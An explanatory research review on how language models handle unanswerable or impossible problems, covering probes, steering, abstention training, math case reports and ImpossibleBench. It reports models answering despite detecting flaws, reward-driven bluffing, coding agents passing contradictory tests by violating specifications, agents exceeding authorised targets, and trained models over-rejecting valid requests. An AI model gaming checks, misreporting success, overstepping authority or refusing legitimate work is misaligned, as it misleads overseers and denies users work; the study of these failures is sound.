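For mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information, there is more evidence that models detect the flaw and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 such problems. The models were instructed to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, but did so for only 18% to 52% of the problems.

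One problem originally defined an operation ⊗ by a ⊗ b = a²/b, and the altered version left out the definition. One model treated ⊗ as addition and got an answer of 0. Between 17% and 29% of replies, depending on the model, contained invented details of this kind. In another 31% to 54%, the model was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, in some cases after repeatedly writing that information was missing.

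The researchers interrupted the chains of thought at natural pauses and asked for an immediate answer. On problems where a model eventually invented an answer, its response when interrupted was "I don't know" in 19% to 47% of cases. On problems where it ran out of tokens, this happened in 53% to 85% of cases. When asked at these points why the problem was unanswerable, the models explained correctly more than 80% of the time. But that question reveals that the problem has a flaw, so this result shows that a model can find the flaw when told to look for one. The interruptions are better evidence, though they suggest that the models detected the flaw only intermittently. In the chains that ended in an invented answer, the models answered "I don't know" at only 6% to 37% of the pauses.

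Liu and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. When the probe then indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, the program inserted text into the chain of thought that ended the reasoning. The text included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to say "I don't know" if it was. The table gives the results on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems.

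| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems | With intervention | Solved answerable problems | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

The method reads the activations but doesn't change them directly, and much of its effect comes from the inserted text. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ending the reasoning early without the instruction raised abstention only to 26.1%. The probe also contributed to the effect. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that triggered the intervention whenever the model gave "I don't know" as an interim answer, abstention was 8 to 32 points lower in the three models they compared.

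The loss of accuracy on answerable problems may be larger in other settings. When Tsvilodub and colleagues applied the same method to another model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and their own set of questions, the false-alarm rate was 33%.

### Impossible mathematics and code

In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) tested whether a model's activations show that a problem is impossible before the model writes anything. They used matched pairs of problems from mathematics and Python programming. One mathematics problem was to find cot(−540°), which is undefined. One programming problem was to give the result of `(1).startswith("1")`, which causes an error because `startswith` works on text, not numbers. Models sometimes answered 0 to the first and True to the second.

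The researchers calculated the average difference between the activations for impossible and valid problems, after removing the main variation among valid problems. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, this direction separated the two kinds of problem with an average AUROC of 0.939. The same method was much worse at separating hard problems from easy ones (0.61), so it was not mainly detecting difficulty. In six base models, the average AUROC on the mathematics problems was about 0.98, so the signal does not depend on post-training.

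Du and Hu then compared this direction with the one that leads models to refuse harmful requests. The cosine between the two averaged only 0.087, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. They conclude that models answer impossible problems because the signal of impossibility doesn't reach the mechanism for refusing, which they call a failure of routing.

But a model doesn't need its mechanism for refusing harmful requests to point out that a calculation is undefined. The researchers also found the direction that separates replies that acknowledged the flaw from those that answered anyway. It too was almost at right angles to the safety direction (cosine 0.08), so the models apparently acknowledged flaws through some other mechanism. Its cosine with the impossibility direction was about 0.40. That partial match is more relevant to why models sometimes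 answer, though it doesn't identify the cause.

Steering showed that the impossibility direction affects replies. Adding it made Mistral 7B treat valid problems as flawed, and subtracting it made the model answer impossible problems that it had previously questioned. These changes occurred 33 to 44 percentage points more often than with a random direction. Results for the other three models in the main experiment were uneven. For example, adding and subtracting the direction both worked on code problems for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-14B, but neither worked on mathematics for Qwen3-14B. Stronger steering often made replies degenerate. Language models did much of the labelling, and the first author checked only the uncertain cases.

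Steering in the main experiment could produce false alarms and remove correct objections, but the experiment didn't test whether steering would stop a model from answering impossible problems. *Dr. No* (2026) comes closer to testing this by steering Qwen3.5-2B with features from a sparse autoencoder. It reports that the model got better at recognizing unanswerable mathematics problems, while its accuracy on answerable ones was largely unchanged.

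### Larger models and new tasks

Most of the evidence from interventions comes from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, because outsiders can't change the activations of a closed model. Nguyen and colleagues found that their decision rule also helped two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and Du and Hu could read the impossibility signal in a 70-billion-parameter model. Neither result shows what causes errors in the leading models of late 2026. Anthropic could trace Claude 3.5 Haiku because it had full access to the model, but Haiku 3.5 is now old.

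These experiments also concern questions that have no answer, or whose answer the model doesn't know. We can learn little from them about altered riddles, rare programming languages or unfamiliar games, where a valid solution exists and abstaining would be a mistake. For the riddle about the cowboy who arrives on Friday and leaves on Monday, researchers could define a similar margin between the familiar answer about a horse and the correct one, that three days passed. They could then test which components raise or lower that margin when only the day of departure changes.

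## Experiments that change training or instructions

Problems in textbooks and on websites nearly always have solutions, so a model trained on them would see few examples of the reply "this cannot be done". On this hypothesis, saying that a problem is impossible is itself a rare task. *TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) gives a similar explanation for why models invent solutions to impossible arithmetic puzzles, but does not count how often such replies appear in training text.

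If the hypothesis is right, training models on unanswerable problems should help models handle them. Researchers can test this by training several copies of one model and varying only the number of such problems in the training data. Other researchers took this approach when they added rare grammatical constructions to pretraining text. Comparing finished models can't test the hypothesis, because developers change many things between versions.

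### Mixing in problems without answers

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini write unanswerable versions of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, so the erased number is 7. The altered version omits "starting with 1", which leaves many possible answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

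The researchers trained four small models, replacing 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems with unanswerable versions. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A model earned 1 point for giving that reply to an unanswerable problem or a correct answer to a solvable one, and 0 points for anything else.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no unanswerable problems, reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on a separate set of unanswerable word problems from 30% to 8%. The table compares this training with the 10% mix. Accuracy is the average over five sets of solvable problems.

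| Model | Abstained, 0% mix | Abstained, 10% mix | Accuracy, 0% mix | Accuracy, 10% mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 53.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 33.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 49.4% | 47.2% |

The smallest model did not abstain reliably until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. Larger shares reduced accuracy on solvable problems more. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on these problems fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

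The scoring helps to explain this downside. Suppose a model solves 60% of solvable problems but can't tell which problems are unanswerable. If 10% of the problems are unanswerable, always answering earns an average of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 points per problem, and always abstaining earns 0.1. If 50% are unanswerable, always answering earns 0.3 and always abstaining earns 0.5. The trained models could partly tell the two kinds apart, but a larger share of unanswerable problems still makes abstaining more favorable when the model is unsure.

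The training also changed how the model responded to questions outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after ordinary training. Shi and colleagues infer that the model had learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge, but they didn't check whether it also abstained on factual questions that have answers.

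### Counting the false alarms

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) measured false alarms separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples, some of which abstained and explained what was missing. They then used reinforcement learning on a set of problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The model earned 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable problem, plus 0.7 if it correctly identified the obstacle, and lost 1 point for abstaining on a solvable one. The table gives the results in percent.

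| Version of the model | Solvable: correct | Solvable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Original, five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Worked examples only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| Full training | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
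| Full training, no penalty for false alarms | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Trained without unanswerable problems | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

The second row is good evidence that precedents matter. Abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 9% to 59%, although only one of the five examples in the prompt was unanswerable. The model's weights didn't change, so it could already produce the right reply. The example may have worked partly by showing that abstaining was acceptable. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, the same method improved the explanations but not the rate of abstention.

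Liang and colleagues conclude that their training preserves performance on solvable problems, because the trained model did better on them than the original did. But it solved 10.3 percentage points fewer of them than the version trained without unanswerable problems. It also gave fewer wrong answers to solvable problems than that version (22.4% instead of 32.0%), so it lost roughly one correct answer for each wrong answer it avoided. On solvable problems, this tradeoff is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good.

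### Puzzles that a program can prove impossible

In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used mazes and other puzzles for which a program can determine with certainty whether each one has a solution, along with competition problems into which a model had inserted contradictions. They trained models with and without the unsolvable problems, and with and without a penalty of half a point for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. The table gives the percentages of solvable problems solved and unsolvable problems rejected.

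| Training | Qwen3-4B: solved | Qwen3-4B: rejected | Qwen3-1.7B: solved | Qwen3-1.7B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 38.8 | 23.0 | 41.7 |
| Solvable only | 57.7 | 62.6 | 22.2 | 68.8 |
| Solvable only, with penalty | 65.2 | 44.4 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| Both kinds | 60.6 | 84.8 | 21.6 | 85.0 |
| Both kinds, with penalty | 62.6 | 81.5 | 24.2 | 74.2 |

Adding unsolvable problems to the training data raised the rejection rate in every comparison. Models can sometimes learn to reject unsolvable problems without such data, though Peng and colleagues claim they can't. Both Qwen3 models rejected many more unsolvable problems after training on solvable ones alone, but the rejection rate of a model based on Llama fell from 34.6% to 4.1%.

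The penalty changes how sure a model should be before it rejects a problem. Let p be the probability that the problem is unsolvable, ε the model's chance of solving it if it is solvable, and ρ the reward for a false alarm. Trying to solve the problem has the higher expected reward when

p < (ε − ρ)/(1 + ε − ρ)

For a weak model with ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.09 without a penalty and 0.375 when ρ = −0.5. Without the penalty, the model should give up even if it estimates a 90% chance that a solution exists.

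Some of the models' rejections may have been indiscriminate. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B rejected more than 80% of the impossible mazes but solved none of the solvable ones.

After longer training, Qwen3-4B rejected 87% of unsolvable logic-grid puzzles, up from 69%, though it had not trained on that type of puzzle. On unsolvable sliding-tile puzzles, also new to it, the rate rose only from 0% to 16%. The model solved fewer than 9% of the solvable logic-grid puzzles, so some of its logic-grid rejections may be indiscriminate.

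### From noticing a gap to abstaining

Even after training, a model can also notice that information is missing and still answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on problems with missing premises, which raised the abstention rate of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters from 21.1% to 63.6%. The trained model noticed the missing information in its chain of thought on 77.8% of the problems, but still answered about a fifth of those.

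The researchers then trained models to begin by judging explicitly whether the problem was answerable and to stop if it wasn't. These models abstained in nearly every case where they noticed a gap. Tsvilodub and colleagues instead rewarded models for reasoning efficiently about whether a task contained all the necessary information. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and chains of thought became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer valid questions.

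### The same problems with different rewards

Adding unanswerable problems to reinforcement learning both gives the model practice with them and rewards it for abstaining. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) kept the problems the same and varied the reward.

In the main task, a model receives some facts, some rules and a goal, and must decide whether the goal follows. It can prove that the goal does not follow by listing everything that does follow. A checker confirms that the list is complete and doesn't contain the goal. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on matched pairs of goals, one derivable and one not, so the model had examples of both answers.

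During reinforcement learning, the model earned b points for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, even when this was false. It earned r points for "underivable" with a correct list. The false answer was a sure thing, while the honest one paid only if the list was right, which happened with probability p. Honesty therefore pays better on average when

p × r > b

At the start, p was 0.77 for the version of the task with proofs two levels deep, so if b is 1, r must exceed about 1.30.

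The results mostly followed this rule. In every run above the threshold, the model could still give the honest answer. In most runs below it, the model came to say "derivable" for at least 80% of the underivable goals, despite its earlier training. Some runs just below the threshold recovered because the model got better at writing correct lists. When p × r was 95% of b, all four runs ended with 68–85% honest answers. Four control runs rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start but no extra reward for improvement. The share of honest answers fell sharply in all four.

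Unlike benchmark scores, these runs support the causal conclusion that rewards can make a model stop answering that something is impossible, even when it has seen many examples of that answer. A probe could still read the right answer from the collapsed models' activations, so the models had not lost the information. Bottman and Oblomkov used small models and designed the reward to favour bluffing, so the experiment doesn't show how often commercial training has this effect.

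Rewarding the honest answer too much caused false alarms. In a bug-finding version of the task, models earned points for showing an input on which a program fails. When p × r was three times b, two models accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct programs.

### An impossible Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) gives the example of 4, 9, 10 and 13, which has the solution (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

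The numbers 1, 1, 2 and 3 have no solution. The last operation must combine either the results from two pairs of numbers or one number with a result made from the other three. Both ways give at most 12, as in (1 + 2) × (1 + 3) and (1 + 1) × 2 × 3. Dividing by a fraction doesn't help, since the best result is (1 + 2) ÷ (1 ÷ 3) = 9.

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on search trees for this game. At each step, a tree lists several possible moves and marks each as promising, a dead end or the goal. When the trained model plays, a program follows each promising move separately until one reaches 24 or none remain. This system solved every solvable game in the test. On 97 of 100 unsolvable games, it stopped without claiming a solution.

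The researchers also trained ordinary sequential versions on single solutions, on whole searches written as one text, and with reinforcement learning. None identified any of the 100 games as unsolvable. In three cases, the version trained on whole searches gave no false solution, but only because its text ran too long.

A system can stop searching without recognising that a problem is impossible. Given 1, 1, 2 and 3, the tree-structured system stops when it runs out of moves, without having to work out that the maximum is 12 or write that the game has no solution. The sequential versions had no default way to stop like this and would have had to produce an unfamiliar reply.

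The system's search was incomplete, so running out of moves didn't prove that a game was impossible, as it would in a complete search. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows up to six results, so there are at most 36 first moves, 18 second moves and 6 third moves, or 3,888 sequences. The system kept only five moves at each step, which gives at most 125 sequences. Its perfect record on solvable games suggests that it usually kept the right moves. The method also needs a definite list of moves to search, so it wouldn't reveal that a question about a dog's medicine omits the dog's weight.

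Training raised the share of unsolvable games that Peng and colleagues' Qwen3-4B, an ordinary sequential model, rejected from 17% to 99%, and the trained model still solved 94.5% of the solvable ones. Gemini 3 Pro rejected 94% of unsolvable games without that training. So the comparison also doesn't show that sequential models can't do this task.

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Training examples that state facts a model hasn't learned might also teach it to make confident claims without knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on such facts led models to give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites later studies that found this fine-tuning increased hallucination in long answers too. A possible reason, described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is that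 fine-tuned models imitate the training examples about unknown facts when they are asked questions whose answers they haven't learned.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a habit of answering caused a model to lose accuracy on familiar facts during fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other familiar facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown ones. When they used only known facts, accuracy stayed high.

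The researchers then taught the model to match invented places with countries. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random codes. The model knew neither kind beforehand, so if a general habit of answering were the main reason it got familiar facts wrong, both kinds should have done equal damage. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on familiar facts by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4. The main cause was therefore interference between similar names. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model more likely to place Milan in Greece, too.

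The experiment measured only the loss of facts the model already knew. It didn't test whether the model abstained when asked about facts it had never known, where a habit of answering could still matter.

Self-distillation, which keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier version, reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2 while still letting the model learn the new ones. Updating only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones.

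### Illogical medical requests

Sometimes a model has the knowledge to reject a request but does so only after a small change to its instructions. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2023 and 2024 to write letters saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. The advice made no sense because the two were the same drug. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match the two names almost perfectly.

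GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama 3 8B did so for 47. Llama 3 70B did best, rejecting 21 requests. When told they could reject the request, GPT-4 rejected 32 and GPT-4o rejected 31, but the Llama models' results hardly changed. When the prompt also told the models to recall how the drug names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 and gave the correct reason, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why they originally complied.

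Llama 3 8B also rejected most requests with both instructions, but usually without identifying the flaw. Refusal counts alone would not show this difference.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of illogical drug requests and suitable rejections. Of 100 test requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 100, up from 12 before fine-tuning, and Llama rejected 99, up from 30. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct reason in 79 of these replies and Llama in 70. The models also became more likely to reject similar requests about singers, writers and places with two names.

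The training also made the models reject some valid requests. Of 20 reasonable requests, including some based on real drug recalls, GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and Llama 3 8B fulfilled 12. These are false-alarm rates of 25% and 40%, although the test was very small. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning did not cause excessive rejection. All 300 training examples were illogical requests, so the models had no examples of requests they should fulfil.

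## Observations of research use and working agents

Training experiments can isolate a cause, but most are done on small models. Much of the evidence on what leading systems do in real work comes from case reports, such as an announcement that a model has settled an old conjecture. A case report can establish that something happens, but not how often, because that depends on how many attempts failed. For example, one new proof refutes the claim that language models can never solve new problems, however many other problems the model failed on.

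### Which results people publish

In summer 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems for less than $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that for a larger release in October, OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published papers on 372 of them. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those posed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so the real success rate may be higher.

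Some announced successes are solutions that had already been published. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had found solutions in published papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems. This literature search was useful, but it does not show whether the model can solve problems without a precedent.

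Public reports of agents' work are also selective. Developers complain online when a coding agent gets round their tests instead of fixing a bug, but few write about a session in which nothing went wrong.

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) avoided this selection by drawing 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics preprints. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all of them, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried those still unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried the rest. Together the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each proposal, and 84% were accepted. No expert checked the proposals, so these figures don't show how many conjectures were solved.

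About 60% of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed review were objects that a specialist would try first. Some exploited careless wording. For example, one reply refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has only one element and was probably meant to be excluded. In the last round, five of the six counterexamples needed a less obvious construction.

The first prompt allowed the verdict "unresolved" and stated that a flawed proof was far worse than an honest admission of failure. GPT-5.6 Sol answered "unresolved" for 118 of the 200 conjectures. A leading model will therefore often report that it has no solution when the instructions make this acceptable, but without expert checks nobody knows how many flawed proofs it submitted.

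### Ten unpublished lemmas

The First Proof project tests models on problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, which poses ten questions from their own research. Each has a proof of roughly five pages or less, and most are lemmas, smaller results needed on the way to a theorem. The mathematicians kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions. The test covers only the last stage of research, after someone has chosen the question and developed the concepts needed to state it.

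No model came close to solving all ten problems in the First Proof math test. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that models gave the organisers confident proofs of every problem, but only two were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those already existed. A web archive held a sketch of the proof for another problem, but the models failed to fill in its gaps.

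OpenAI believed that six of its ten answers were probably correct, though mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one. Its in-house models had worked for a week with feedback from experts, and for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts to submit, so it is hard to say how much the models did alone.

For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves and gave them 24 hours and no human help. In June, 30 experts graded the anonymous solutions, passing those that needed at most minor corrections (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that combines ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with other models. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits ProofCouncil with six or seven of the ten problems and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone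 with four or five. The scores are ranges because a few solutions were borderline.

The organisers had screened these problems by giving the candidates to several leading models for up to 30 minutes each. No model solved any of the ten that made the final list. The organisers also dropped two candidates after models traced the answers to existing papers. The test was therefore probably harder than a random selection of lemmas.

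In October, five systems tried ten new problems:

| System | Main models | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The problems changed between rounds, so the higher scores don't measure improvement exactly. But each of the ten October problems was solved by at least one system, and the models could not have memorized unpublished proofs.

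In the June round, systems did best on problems that resembled published results. Richard Schwartz had proved a theorem about paper Möbius bands and restated it for a different kind of map, so that the published theorem did not apply directly. Three of the four systems solved the new version by translating his proof, two of them without citing it. No system made substantial progress on Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry. But success did not always depend on having a similar proof to follow. One system solved a problem about random differential equations by a route that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees.

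The referees also noticed that solutions often included routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest ones only briefly, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Momus, a Princeton harness, tried to prove the wrong answer to one problem, much as other models have produced proofs of false theorems.

The instructions may have encouraged such attempts. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was prompted not to return until it had a complete proof. For the October round, First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores so that giving no answer would be better than giving a wrong one, the kind of rule Kalai and colleagues recommend. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Siege withheld solutions to five of the ten problems, scoring zero on each, and solved three of the five it submitted. GPT-6 Astra submitted solutions to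 all ten and got three wrong. These systems use different models, so the comparison doesn't show how many correct answers Siege lost by withholding solutions.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches space near each point. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) states the conjecture that if this determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map reverses the first. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1, and the map from (x, y) to (x − y², y) reverses it.

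A map refutes the conjecture if it has a constant non-zero determinant but sends two different points to the same place. Either property is easy to achieve alone. In one dimension, x² sends both 2 and −2 to 4, but its derivative, 2x, is not constant.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a map with both properties. The formula fitted into a single social media post, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. The map refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions and leaves the two-dimensional case open. Mathematicians had published several flawed proofs of the conjecture but no counterexample, so the model had no solution to copy. Because an expert worked with the model, the result is weaker evidence of what the model would have found alone.

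### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge also released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from the known "trivial" zeros, they all lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2. In October, OpenAI's model had proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

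The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* confirmed both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

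### Whether checking can replace precedent

One explanation for these successes is that automatic checking can make up for a lack of similar past examples. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving an unfamiliar problem on each attempt. If it makes 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A program that reliably checks the answers can then discard the wrong ones, whereas a user without such a check would have no way to pick the right answer out of 300. Error messages may also help by showing the model where an attempt went wrong. But checking doesn't help if the model has no chance of producing a solution.

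The best direct support comes from *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026), in which agents wrote proofs in Lean. The most capable agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A simpler agent that only alternated between writing a proof and checking it solved the same nine Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest. The success rates of 2.5% and 9% are low, but the check identifies which results are correct. Agents that learned to program in rare languages with an interpreter also fit this explanation.

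The Jacobian counterexample only partly fits. Anyone can check a candidate by calculating the determinant and applying the map to two points. But Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find this one, so the model must have been good at choosing what to try.

The Riemann proof is harder to classify. Lean confirmed that the finished proof is correct, but this does not show how much failed checks guided Claude towards it. Alpöge's direction could also have made up for a lack of precedent.

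First Proof does not fit this pattern well, because GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the problems alone even though the solutions were ordinary mathematical prose, which no program can reliably verify. An article by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences quotes Mohammed Abouzaid on "how hard it is to check these solutions" even for people.

Harnesses can use other models to look for errors. ProofCouncil solved about two more problems than its main OpenAI model in both June and October, at 27 and 52 times the cost respectively. But MerLean solved three fewer than GPT-6 Astra did alone, so adding a harness doesn't always help.

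Checks by language models can also fail. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly declared a problem solved. Two reviewers, one using Gemini and one using GPT, rejected the proof on its merits. A third, using Claude, returned a technical error, which the program recorded as another rejection. The outcome was right in this case, but the same rule could count a technical error against a correct proof.

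OpenAI's October release also suggests that checking is not the whole explanation. By Leech and colleagues' count, 42% of the 372 results came with complete Lean proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which are often the easiest results to check. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports the company's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. A mathematician could therefore have given little guidance on those results, though the agent may have checked its own work as it went.

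Even a perfect check verifies only the statement it is given. A mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement in Lean matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE points out. For example, the trivial group may be a counterexample to a conjecture as written but not to the conjecture as intended.

### When the tests contradict the task

In programming, the tests used to check an agent's work can be wrong. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. One version of each task had a test that expected a wrong result, and the other had two tests that required incompatible results. An agent could pass all the tests only by violating the specification. The instructions gave priority to the specification, so the right response was to report the contradiction.

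The eight models were from 2025. Under the strictest instructions, GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered software repair tasks that contained a wrong test, 54% of those with incompatible tests, and only 2.9% of the short programming exercises with a wrong test. More capable models generally had higher pass rates, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 had lower ones than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Zhong and colleagues ran the original solutions against the altered software repair tasks to filter out invalid alterations. They could not check the short exercises this way because those had no standard solutions, so a few of the exercises may have been possible after all.

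On the short exercises with incompatible tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest prompt, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. This suggests that GPT-5 could recognise the contradictions but usually didn't act on them without being told to. One of the loose prompts also asked for all the tests to pass, which made the instructions contradictory and gave the model some reason to make the tests pass.

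On the larger software repairs, wording mattered less. Loosening the instructions raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Letting the agent end the task and ask for human help worked better for OpenAI's models, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss on the unaltered tasks. It did much less for Opus 4.1.

Feedback helps agents with unfamiliar languages, but here it also increased false successes. When agents could resubmit after failing, the average pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on valid repairs and from 33% to 38% on impossible ones. An agent that keeps trying until the tests pass will solve more valid tasks, but it will also pass the tests on more impossible ones without solving them.

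### Missing images and unreported obstacles

Developers run similar tests on their own models. In a test reported in *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025), OpenAI removed the pictures from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. Its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 had high failure rates on ImpossibleBench two months later, so its improvement in admitting that a picture is missing evidently did not fully carry over to reporting contradictory software tests.

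In September 2026 OpenAI described a test of whether agents exceed their authority when a task is hard or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, an agent can stay within its authority and still fail to tell the user that it could not finish the task.

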